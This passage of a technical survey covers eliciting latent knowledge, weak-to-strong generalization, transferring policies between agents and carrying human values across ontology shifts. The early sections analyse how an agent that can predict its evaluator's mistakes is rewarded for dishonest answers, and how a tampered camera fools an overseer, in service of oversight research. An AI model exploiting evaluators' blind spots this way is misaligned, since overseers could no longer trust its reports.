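Friedl and colleagues say the result rules out any strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour and is certain to produce an honest agent. The formal theorem is narrower because it applies only to indifferent training algorithms. A training algorithm can favour simple or fast solutions even if all the feedback concerns behaviour. If developers could prove that an algorithm always favoured honest agents, the theorem would not apply to it. ARC's counterexamples show why such a proof would be difficult.

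Their other theorem covers mistakes during training. If the agent can predict the evaluator's mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. For example, suppose the agent sees signs of a bug that the engineer usually overlooks. It estimates a 10 percent chance that the code is correct but an 80 percent chance that the engineer will call it correct. Answering "correct" then earns the reward 80 percent of the time, and the honest answer earns it only 20 percent of the time. Random mistakes that the agent can't predict need not have this effect. (This theorem has some further technical conditions, including that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward.)

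Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question refers to one of these variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Real systems may not meet these conditions, but assuming them makes the impossibility result stronger, because it holds even when no translation between ontologies is needed. The assumptions leave open what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponded to the question.

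The theorem leaves several ways to get an honest agent. Training may produce one, though this isn't guaranteed. Developers might extend the training conditions to cover every situation in which the evaluator would make a mistake, though this requires correct labels for those situations. They could also use feedback on the agent's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest exploring in experiments.

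### Train on easy cases and test on hard ones

Experiments can test how far labels on easy cases carry over to hard ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight language models on each of 12 tasks, giving 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". On the addition task, for instance, "Bob" prompts train the model to label a sum true only if its first digit is one too high, as in 31 + 45 = 86.

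The reporter was a probe, a linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The correct answer and the model's output agree on Alice's questions, so a probe could learn to track either one. Testing it on Bob's questions, where the two can differ, shows which one it learned.

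They scored the probes by the probability that a random "true" example gets a higher score than a random "false" one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method closed 75 percent of this gap, which corresponds to a score of about 0.79. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it closed 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. The results for hard questions varied greatly by task:

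| Task | Share of the gap closed on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Multiplication | 88% |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 86% |
| Addition | 81% |
| Subtraction | 49% |
| Science questions | 40% |

Some of the probes were trained without labels, by looking for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation have opposite values. This doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so a probe and its reflection fit equally well. Mallen and colleagues used labelled examples to choose between them, reversing any probe that did worse than chance.

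More data didn't necessarily help these probes. One method closed 54 percent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when trained on all the questions, even though the researchers used correct labels to choose its direction. Bob's systematic answers may have added another consistent pattern for it to detect.

Probes on the middle layers usually carried over better than probes on later layers, which somewhat supports ARC's idea of reading the predictor before it finishes computing its output. But the experiment was easier than the diamond problem. The models had learned the correct answers from labelled examples, and the probes had to distinguish the truth only from a simple rule triggered by a name, not from a detailed model of what people would believe.

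In some cases, a warning would be enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* considers how to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from predictions in which tampering only makes it appear to stay. Mallen and colleagues tested a detector that measures how unusual a model's activations are compared with those for Alice's easy questions. It scored 0.95 at separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's, without any examples of untruthful behaviour. However, all of Bob's prompts also contained an unfamiliar name, which may have made them easier to detect.

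### Strong models with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied labels that contain mistakes. They trained a small language model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

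The ceiling is the large model's score when it is trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

With a teacher at roughly the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. An extra training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and no method worked consistently on every kind of task.

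These results are consistent with the theorem about predictable mistakes, which applies only to agents that earn the highest possible reward. Copying the teacher's mistakes would have earned the students a better training score, but they had not learned to reproduce their teachers perfectly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that too much training can make a strong model overfit the weak labels. It also finds that the teacher's quality is one of the main limits on the student's performance.

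In image classification, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that students recovered a smaller share of the gap as their teachers became weaker relative to the ceiling. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), builds on the same three-step comparison.

Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their experiments may be too optimistic. First, a large model may not already represent a small model's mistakes, but future models will probably represent human reasoning well, which would make a human simulator easier to learn. Second, GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human text, which included examples of performance at the level the researchers wanted to elicit. Knowledge that no human has might be harder to elicit.

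### From simple facts to harder ones

In Mallen and colleagues' experiment, the easy and hard questions came from the same tasks. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) tested whether probes trained on one task work on others. Probes trained on one kind of simple factual statement worked well on other simple facts but poorly on harder factual tasks, under all five prompt styles.

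A probe could fail on a hard task because it follows the wrong signal or because the model has no clear signal to follow. Training a new probe directly on the hard task helps distinguish these explanations. On a task about counting cities in a list, even a probe trained on that task scored only about 0.8, where guessing would score 0.5. Most of the drop appeared with lists of just three cities, and longer lists made little difference. On another hard task, a probe trained directly scored almost 1.0. The model's activations therefore separated true statements from false ones on that task, but the probes trained on labeled simple facts had not learned to use the right signal.

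## Transfer policies and goals between agents through paired states

Anchors can also connect two agents so that one can reuse a skill the other has learned. The agents may differ in their bodies or cameras, or only in their learned representations of the same scene.

Researchers usually describe such an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy that yields the most reward over time.

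To reuse an expert's policy, a learner maps its own state to the corresponding expert state, looks up the expert's action there, and maps that action back to one of its own. This requires counterparts for both states and actions. The mapping must also preserve transitions, so that taking the counterpart of an action in the counterpart of a state leads to the counterpart of the next state. The rewards must correspond too, or the learner may carry out the policy perfectly without achieving anything of value.

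### Compare states by reward and future behaviour

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. This is a fragile test, because a tiny change in one probability can break it. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replace it with a distance that grows gradually as the states diverge. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between a state *s* in one process and a state *s*′ in another as

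*d*(*s*, *s*′) = maxₐ { |*R*₁(*s*, *a*) − *R*₂(*s*′, *a*)| + γ*W*(*P*₁(· | *s*, *a*), *P*₂(· | *s*′, *a*)) }.

*R* is the reward and *P* the distribution over next states. *W* is the smallest average distance, measured by *d*, that probability must move between states to turn one distribution into the other. Since *d* appears on both sides, the calculation starts with *d* = 0 everywhere and repeats until the values settle.

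The optimal values of two states differ by at most *d*. Tao and colleagues also prove that if every learner state has an expert counterpart within distance ε, a learner using an optimal expert policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the loss is at most 1.

This distance compares only actions with the same name, so it can't represent symmetries of the environment, as *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) points out. A "lax" version matches each action to its closest counterpart, as Rosas does. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives an example of two equally valuable states whose useful actions have different names. The ordinary distance between them is as large as their value, but the lax distance is zero.

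Both versions take the rewards as given, so they can't determine how much a new distinction matters. Suppose an agent earns 1 at each step while a clear stone sits on a pedestal, and a new sensor then lets it tell diamond from glass. Either stone stays in place unless someone touches it. If we copy the old reward to both new states, the distance between them is zero. If we give glass a reward of 0 instead, the distance becomes 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The transitions are the same in both cases, so we can't tell which distance is right without judging how much reward glass should earn.

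### Pair states from a skill both agents have

In *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Devin and colleagues (2017) transferred skills from a simulated three-link robot arm to a four-link one. Both arms could already do some simpler tasks, such as reaching for a target or inserting a peg. The researchers assumed that the arms worked at about the same speed and paired the states the arms reached at the same time step.

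They then trained two networks, *f* and *g*, to place paired states close together in a common space by reducing ‖*f*(*s*) − *g*(*t*)‖ for each pair (*s*, *t*). Mapping every state to zero would make all these distances zero, so they also required a decoder to reconstruct each arm's state from its position in the common space. When the four-link arm learned a new task, it received extra reward for staying close, in this space, to the path of the three-link arm.

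The new task was to reach through a narrow opening and press a button. The four-link arm's ordinary reward depended only on how far the button had moved, so the arm earned nothing for moving toward it. The arm never succeeded in 75 rounds of training without transfer, but with transfer it succeeded almost every time after seven rounds. Pairs from all three simpler tasks worked better than pairs from any one of them.

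A network that mapped one arm's states directly to the other's failed. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because some parts of one arm's state have no counterpart in the other's, and that a common space can leave those parts out.

### Pair tasks instead of states

*Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2019) presents GAMA, a method that uses demonstrations of the same tasks by both agents but doesn't need paired states. The demonstrations may start in different places and run at different speeds. GAMA learns one map for states and another for actions. The translated expert policy has to imitate the learner's own demonstrations, and the translated transitions have to be hard for a discriminator to distinguish from the expert's.

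Each shared task rules out the maps that don't fit it, so the task labels work as coarse anchors. They pair sets of demonstrations but not individual states. Unlike demonstrations of "return to the middle", demonstrations of "reach the left target" can rule out a mirror-image map.

The learned state maps were much closer to the intended ones than those of the best alternative method:

| Agents | Average error, GAMA | Average error, best alternative |
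|---|---|---|
| Two pendulums | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Pendulum and pole on a cart | 0.18 | 1.62 |
| Two views of the same arm | 0.09 | 5.12 |

Some alternatives paired states by stretching one recording in time to fit the other, which worked badly because the demonstrations were too dissimilar. GAMA also used reaching tasks to align two views of an arm 180 degrees apart, then transferred the skill of tracing letters. An earlier method had handled a 30-degree difference on a reaching task but failed on this test.

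### A mirrored maze

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, use neither paired states nor shared tasks. Their method, GWIL, needs only one demonstration by the expert. It compares distances within the expert's behaviour with distances within the learner's, using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

GW² = min over *u* of Σ |*d*_E(*x*, *x*′) − *d*_A(*y*, *y*′)|² *u*(*x*, *y*) *u*(*x*′, *y*′).

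Here *x* and *x*′ are state-action pairs from the expert's path, *y* and *y*′ are pairs from the learner's, and *u*(*x*, *y*) is the weight that matches *x* with *y*. The formula never compares *x* with *y* directly, so the two agents can have different numbers of joints or sensors. The learner earns more reward when this distance is smaller.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that this recovers an optimal policy up to an isometry (a rearrangement that preserves distances) if the two processes have the same structure, including the same rewards. A small invented maze shows why this qualification matters.

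The expert's maze is shaped like a T. The expert starts at the foot, walks three cells up to the junction, turns right and walks two cells to a charger. The learner's maze is the mirror image, so its charger is at the left end. The learner gets no reward from the charger during training and has only the expert's demonstration to follow.

Turning left and turning right both produce a path with the same internal distances as the expert's. The actions don't distinguish the two paths either, because "left" and "right" are equally different from "up". Both paths have a Gromov-Wasserstein distance of zero from the demonstration, so the learner may go to the wrong end.

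Like the corridor's middle cell, the starting cells and the junctions are useless as anchors. Pairing the right end of the expert's maze with the left end of the learner's breaks the tie. We can then also compare how far each path is from its own paired end, here in straight-line distances:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (junction) | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, from the right end | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
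| Learner turning left, from the left end | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Learner turning right, from the left end | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Pairing the expert's "right" action with the learner's "left" would also work. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a related method, keypoint-guided transport, for when some pairs are available.

Fickinger and colleagues tested GWIL on a reflected maze, and the learner found an optimal route. But in their maze, every policy isometric to an optimal one is also optimal, so the test couldn't reveal a wrong reflection. A wrong reflection did show up in another of their experiments, where a simulated two-legged walker imitating a running cheetah moved forwards or backwards depending on the random seed.

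They suggest running the method with several seeds to find an optimal policy. This works only if someone can tell which direction is forwards in the walker's world. A pair of states in which both robots are moving forwards would provide this information before training.

### Stitch an encoder to another agent's controller

Two agents with the same body may still be unable to share network parts, because their networks represent the same scene differently. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) split each agent into an image encoder and a controller that chooses actions. They trained agents to drive a simulated car with different grass colours, camera distances and driving tasks, then combined encoders and controllers from different agents.

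They made the anchors by replaying the same actions in two versions of the simulator, starting from the same random seed. Corresponding frames then show the same moment and differ only in appearance. When only a colour differed, they could simply recolour the pixels.

R3L trains each controller on relative representations, which describe a frame by its similarity to the anchors. The encoder changes during training, so the anchors' representations change too. Maiorca notes that this makes training less stable, and R3L compensates by averaging the anchors over time. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) describe a later method, SAPS, in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*. SAPS instead fits an affine map between two existing encoders, so nobody has to retrain the controllers.

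The table gives the average score for each driving task over encoders trained on green, red and blue grass and on a distant camera. The last column is for ordinary agents that kept their own encoders:

| Controller's task | No alignment | R3L | SAPS | No stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driving | 155 | 727 | 809 | 829 |
| Driving below a speed limit | 69 | 403 | 774 | 996 |
| Controls in a different order | 183 | 742 | 814 | 879 |
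| No "do nothing" action | 240 | 786 | 767 | 889 |

Part of R3L's weakness on the speed-limit task came from training, since an R3L agent with its own encoder scored only 624. SAPS did much better but still scored well below the ordinary agent, and its scores varied widely between runs.

Games that penalize small errors were harder. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, stitched R3L agents averaged between −7 and 8, with standard deviations close to 20, so some won easily while others lost badly. Agents that kept their own encoders averaged at least 20.

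In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, SAPS averaged a score of 28 under the usual gravity, compared with about 200 for ordinary agents. It scored below −200 with a controller trained for weaker gravity. Yet paired frames had very similar representations after alignment, so close agreement at the anchors didn't guarantee a safe landing. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that a slight misalignment was enough to send the craft off course.

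They also warn that an affine map may not be enough for larger differences between environments, and that pairs are hard to collect when events are random. Replaying the same actions works only if they have the same effects each time.

*UniLatent*, from late 2026, applies similar ideas to robots. It uses paired images of two robots to train one robot's encoder to reproduce the features that a fixed encoder computes from the other robot's images. Both robots' actions are represented by the gripper's position and orientation and whether it is open, so the actions need no separate mapping. This shared representation supplies anchors in advance, as the shared action names do in de Blanc's corridors.

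*UMI-Bridge* (2026) combines videos of people with recordings from a hand-held gripper. Pairing clips from the two sources improved the match between them beyond what a shared network and action labels achieved, though performance on the gripper data fell modestly. But paired clips were not enough on their own. When the researchers kept the pairs but removed the action labels, the share of head-camera clips matched to the right wrist-camera clip within five guesses fell from 18 to 4 percent.

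### Competence and goals

A learner that turns the wrong way in the T-shaped maze has acquired the expert's competence but not its goal. It walks to the junction, turns and reaches the end of an arm without any errors in movement.

Most of these experiments can't show whether a goal would transfer, because the researchers had already defined it for the new agent. Gupta and colleagues' four-link arm received the button's reward throughout training. Ricciardi and colleagues' controllers had learned their driving tasks before anyone attached a new encoder. In *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (2026), each robot demonstrates three tasks and is then tested on tasks that only another robot has demonstrated. This is a demanding test of competence, but the researchers had already chosen every task and shown it to some robot.

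Kim et al. and Fickinger et al. come closer to transferring a goal, since their learners can imitate a new task without seeing its reward. But the researchers could recognise success because they knew what the learner was supposed to do.

If nobody has defined a reward for the new environment, we can copy the old one through the mapping, as de Blanc did with utilities. Suppose we do this in the maze with the wrong map, which pairs the right end with the right end. The copied reward is then at the right end of the learner's maze, but the charger is at the other end. Movements and rewards still match exactly under this map, so the bisimulation distance between counterparts is zero, and Tao and colleagues' bound guarantees only that the expert's policy loses none of the copied reward. Someone has to check where the charger is, which is the information the missing anchor would have supplied.

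## Carry values across an ontology shift with labelled anchors

In the mirrored maze, someone can go and see where the charger is, but many things people value are harder to check. You may want strangers to be happy even if you never meet them, and if you do see one smiling, the smile may be forced.

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth points out that human values depend on latent variables, quantities that a world model infers rather than observes. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are latent because our senses receive only light, sound and so on. People care about the actual state of these things, not just their estimates of it. But these things are variables in a person's model, and an AI with a different model may have nothing that corresponds to them. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to a person's latent variables, and to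 explain what makes a correspondence correct.

Sometimes a concept in the old ontology has no counterpart in the new one. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that plans with this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model contains no ghosts, so the goal refers to nothing in it.

Feedback can also miss a counterpart that does exist. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some worlds contain a mass killing that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks them highly. The person gives a low rank only to worlds where the pictures show news reports of the killing. The AI may conclude that the person objects to the news coverage. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead works only if they can predict the effects. Someone from before modern biology could not have judged a plan that used genetic engineering.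 The AI can learn even less from people's choices, because they give no information about how much someone values things the choices can't affect.

### Separate what happened from what the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use linear algebra to work out what feedback reveals when the evaluator may be mistaken. They describe each trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, by how strongly it has certain features:

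| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ(ξ) | The true strength of each feature in trajectory ξ |
| ε(*o*) | The strength that the evaluator believes each feature has, after observing *o* |
| *R* | How much the evaluator values one unit of each feature |
| *V* | The rewards *R* that we consider possible in advance, which form a linear subspace |

The trajectory's return, meaning its real value to the evaluator, is the sum of its true feature strengths, each multiplied by its reward. The evaluator's score is the same sum with believed strengths:

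return(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), *R*⟩, score(*o*) = ⟨ε(*o*), *R*⟩.

Let Λ be the linear map that turns rewards into returns, and *E* the one that turns rewards into scores. Suppose the true rewards are *R*, but some other rewards *R*′ in *V* give the same scores. Then *E*(*R*′ − *R*) = 0, so the difference lies in ker *E*, the set of changes in reward that leave every score the same. This difference changes the returns by Λ(*R*′ − *R*). Conversely, adding any change in both ker *E* and *V* to the true rewards gives another set of rewards that fits. The scores therefore leave the returns ambiguous by exactly

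Λ(ker *E* ∩ *V*).

This set doesn't depend on the scores, so if we know what the evaluator will observe and believe, we can compute the ambiguity before asking for any.

Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator complete if the ambiguity is zero. They prove that a model is complete if the true features of every trajectory are a weighted sum of believed features,

λ(ξ) = Σ *z*ₒ ε(*o*).

The return is then the same weighted sum of the scores. If *V* contains all possible rewards, this condition is also necessary. It resembles the earlier rule for linear maps, in which anchors determine a point exactly when the point is a linear combination of them. But here each label counts as an anchor at the situation the evaluator believed was real, which may not be the actual one.

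In one example, a child scores four stories with different amounts of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The four stories' believed feature vectors are linearly independent, so the scores of −3, 1, 0 and 4 determine the rewards for the four features, which are −2, 2, 1 and −1. We can then predict how much the child will like any other story from its features.

### A diamond and a screen

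The vault from *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives a smaller example. Suppose there are two features, "diamond present" and "screen shows diamond", and the owner values the diamond at 1 and the picture at 0. The owner always believes that the two go together, so the believed features are either (1, 1), which scores 1, or (0, 0), which scores 0. Any two rewards that add up to 1 fit these scores:

| Reward for diamond | Reward for picture | Diamond and picture | Neither | Picture only (tampered screen) |
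|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Here ker *E* contains all multiples of (1, −1). Any number of additional labels of the same kind would only repeat the same equation, so the value of a tampered screen would still be unknown.

Now suppose the owner learns that someone has tampered with the screen, and scores this situation as 0. The believed features are (0, 1), so this one label is enough to establish that the picture is worth 0 and the diamond 1. A score for a blank screen would also work if the owner knows that the diamond is still there.

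A suspicion can be enough if we know how strong it is. If the owner sees the picture but thinks the diamond has only a 20 percent chance of being present, the believed features are (0.2, 1) and the score is 0.2. Together with the first equation, this again gives rewards of 1 and 0. Weak suspicions make the result much more sensitive to errors in the scores. With believed features of (0.99, 1), the diamond's reward is the difference between two scores divided by 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in one score changes the reward by 1.

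These calculations depend on knowing what the owner believed. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and fakes the picture, and the fooled owner gives a score of 1. If we know the owner was fooled, we treat the score as a judgement about (1, 1) and learn nothing false. If we assume the owner knew about the theft, we treat it as a judgement about (0, 1) and wrongly conclude that the picture is worth 1 and the diamond 0.

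Lang and Forré give a similar example with code. A reviewer overlooks a security flaw, so their scores are compatible with a return function that rewards such flaws. Adding one program whose flaw the reviewer notices removes the ambiguity, even though the earlier mistake is still in the data.

### Symmetries that values share

The ties that symmetries created in earlier sections are harmless if the tied situations have equal value. Lang and Forré show how knowing that the values are equal can make a model complete. In their example, a robot hand and a button occupy cells of a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid from below, which shows each object's column but not its row, and also sees when the hand presses. The evaluator considers every trajectory that fits this view equally likely.

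Each trajectory looks the same as its upside-down mirror image. If we add 1 to the reward for pressing in one state and subtract 1 from the reward for pressing in its mirror image, the changes cancel in every score, so the returns don't uniquely determine the rewards.

If we know the evaluator doesn't care which way round the grid is, mirrored states must have equal rewards and this change is impossible. That leaves only three kinds of position, with the hand in the button's cell, next to it or diagonally opposite. Lang and Forré also assume that only pressing can earn a reward. One view is compatible only with pressing from the diagonal position, so its score determines that reward. A second view then determines the reward for the adjacent position, and a third the reward for the button's own cell.

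The result depends on the assumption being correct. Suppose the evaluator actually values pressing the button at 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row. A reward of 0.5 in both rows would fit every score perfectly, so nobody could detect the mistake from the scores.

### Use a substitute for the evaluator's beliefs

Nobody can list all of a person's concepts or know exactly what they believe after every observation. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model is enough if it covers the true one, meaning that for every possible reward in the true model, the substitute has a reward that gives the same returns and scores. If the substitute is also complete, any of its rewards that fits the scores gives the correct returns.

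A substitute covers the true model if a single linear map turns the substitute's true features into the person's true features and the substitute's believed features into the person's believed features. For example, an AI might have separate features for a diamond on the pedestal and a diamond in the safe, while the owner's "diamond present" feature is their sum. A reward of 1 for the owner's feature then becomes a reward of 1 for each of the AI's two features. Nobody needs to find the map, because coverage only requires that it exists.

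Lang and Forré propose using a capable AI model's internal activations as the substitute's features. One version of the model reads the whole trajectory, and the other reads only what the evaluator observed, so it should share the evaluator's blind spots. Developers would fit a linear reward to the second version's activations using the evaluator's scores, then apply that reward to the first version's activations.

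If the evaluator's only handicap is missing information, the second version could be the same model. Otherwise, developers could prompt the model to think like a human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable copy from its training. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal, because a prompt might change what a model writes without changing how it represents the situation. They don't test the proposal experimentally. The theory assumes that returns are linear in the features and that the map is exact.

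A substitute can't replace the informed label, because a substitute is at least as ambiguous as the true model. So if the owner always believes that the diamond and the picture go together, every covering substitute is ambiguous too. More generally, if a harmful feature can occur, the evaluator must sometimes believe that it is present.

### Concepts that other models must contain

Another approach is to look for concepts that are certain to have a counterpart in another model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. The agents may explain these parts with different latent variables, but each latent variable must account for everything that links *X*₁ and *X*₂, so that the two are independent once we know it. This condition is called mediation.

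Alice's latent variable is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that we can work out its value from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is approximately natural. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of it, and once we know the temperature, the detailed state of one portion reveals almost nothing about a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent variable is natural, any latent variable Bob uses determines it. This is because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given the value of Bob's variable, but we can compute Alice's variable from either of them and always get the same answer. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so Alice's variable has just one possible value for each value of Bob's.

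No weaker condition guarantees this. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, since it trivially accounts for any link between *X*₁ and *X*₂, or he could use *X*₂ for the same reason. Alice's variable therefore has to be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always shows whether most flips in the first were heads, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the first batch's majority.

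This could help concepts survive an ontology shift. If an old theory and its replacement agree about two parts of the world, and the new theory explains everything that links those parts, then any natural latent variable of the old theory is a function of the new theory's variables.

### Where the guarantee stops

People may value something that isn't natural. Suppose a jeweller makes a perfect copy of your grandmother's ring. You may care which ring is the original, but no measurement of either ring can show which it is, so the redundancy condition fails. Another agent's model might still contain the distinction, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

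Whether a concept is natural also depends on which parts of the world we consider. If we consider two frames of the vault's camera recording, the natural concept is what the screen shows, because a perfectly faked recording contains no trace of the missing diamond. If we consider a scale under the pedestal and an X-ray of the vault, the natural concept is closer to which object is in the vault.

Translation is also harder when the agents' predictions differ, which is common because people usually adopt a new ontology when it predicts better than the old one. Wentworth and Lorell had already shown in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* how badly translation can fail in this case. They imagine a channel that receives a million random bits and outputs another million. One agent is almost sure the output copies the input, and the other is almost sure it is unrelated noise. Each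 gives the other's theory a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰.

The two agents' predictions differ by only about 50 bits in Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure. But the first agent's natural latent variable is the whole million-bit message, and the second agent's is empty. Both variables satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

Wentworth and Lorell's partial remedy is to build each agent's latent variable by replacing every part of the data with a random value drawn from the agent's predictions for that part given the others. The information in the two variables still differs by about a million bits, but the agents now agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. They also prove a general bound, which they call mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows. A commenter on the post questioned whether this sensitivity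 is a fault, since one short paper can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain and rightly change how its readers think.

### What a label adds

Even when the theorem guarantees a counterpart, someone still has to work out which concept a word refers to. Wentworth and Lorell observe that babies learn a new word from only a few examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it.

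Suppose a word applies to some of 20 objects. If any set of them is possible, a learner needs a label for every object, but if only 1,000 sets are plausible, ten well-chosen yes-or-no labels can be enough.

But "diamond present" and "screen shows diamond" can both be natural concepts because they describe different parts of the world, so even a short list may include both. Choosing between them still requires a label from someone who knows about the tampering.

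### Concepts that language models share

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, September 2026) provided some evidence that different models contain many of the same concepts. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers normally train a separate dictionary for each model, but Ognev and colleagues trained a single dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They gave all four models the same passages, so the activations on those passages worked as anchors.

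The shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much of the variation in activations as separate dictionaries did. For 88 of 90 features selected for study, a single description, written blind, fitted all four models. The selection matters, because in a broader test only about a tenth of feature-model pairs had a clear description, and separate dictionaries did no better.

Part of the agreement comes from training, which rewards features that can reconstruct every model's activations. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the dictionary and attached three new models to it. Six features they had already interpreted responded to the same contexts in the new models as in the original four, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.99.

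Ognev and colleagues also steered the models by strengthening one feature at a time. At matched strengths, the same feature pushed every model towards the same concept. But scores for how features respond to text had an average correlation of only 0.52 between models, and scores for how features affect outputs only 0.48. Features that detect particular words never steered the models. They conclude that the models use the shared features in partly different ways. A feature also need not represent a whole concept, since the word "United" appeared as two features.

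Other researchers transfer interventions directly. *PRISM* (2026) runs a smaller language model and its larger sibling on the same harmless inputs and fits a linear map from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's. It then takes a direction that changes the smaller model's behaviour and maps it into the larger model. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) maps one model's activations into another, applies a steering vector there, and maps the resulting change back. Its tests use three sets of harmful requests, with another model judging whether the responses are safe.

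Harmless anchors may not cover the direction that matters for safety. Before fitting its map, *PRISM* keeps only the components along which the anchor activations vary most. Any part of the intervention outside these components disappears in the transfer.

None of this shows that the models share values. Two models can represent theft the same way even if one avoids it and the other doesn't. Steering can make a model refuse a request, but that doesn't show how it would rank two outcomes that nobody has asked about. The models in these experiments also learned from similar human text, so the results provide little evidence about a future system with concepts that people don't have. And if every model represents "screen shows diamond", agreement between them won't prevent a system from valuing the wrong thing.

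### When one concept becomes two

The two approaches complement each other. Natural latents and shared features can suggest which concepts to consider, while belief models show how to interpret people's scores and whether the scores are enough. Only belief models deal with how much people value something, so they come closer to carrying values across an ontology shift. However, they require knowing a person's beliefs, which is often the hardest part. Both approaches also assume there is already something definite to translate.

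Suppose a new ontology divides "diamond" into natural and laboratory-grown, and the owner has always valued diamonds at 1 without knowing of the difference. The simplest translation gives both kinds a reward of 1. If the owner's scores concern stones that are equally likely to be either kind, a reward of 2 for either kind and 0 for the other fits just as well. Describing the two kinds to the owner and asking for a score for each resolves this if the owner has a preference or is indifferent.

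Sometimes people have no settled view. Until the middle of the twentieth century, heartbeat and brain function nearly always stopped within minutes of each other, so almost everyone judged dead had lost both. Ventilators then made it possible to keep the heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. No number of earlier judgements could determine whether such a patient was dead. Naturalness doesn't help either, because both conditions leave plenty of evidence and a good medical model needs to represent both. Many countries now count the permanent loss of all brain function as death, but some people still reject this.

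An AI can sometimes avoid the question. If the rewards for the diamond and the picture add up to 1 and neither is negative, then keeping the diamond and an accurate picture of it is at least as good as any other outcome, whatever the exact rewards are. Similarly, a doctor needs a definition of death to decide whether to turn off a ventilator, but not to treat a patient whose heart and brain can both be saved.

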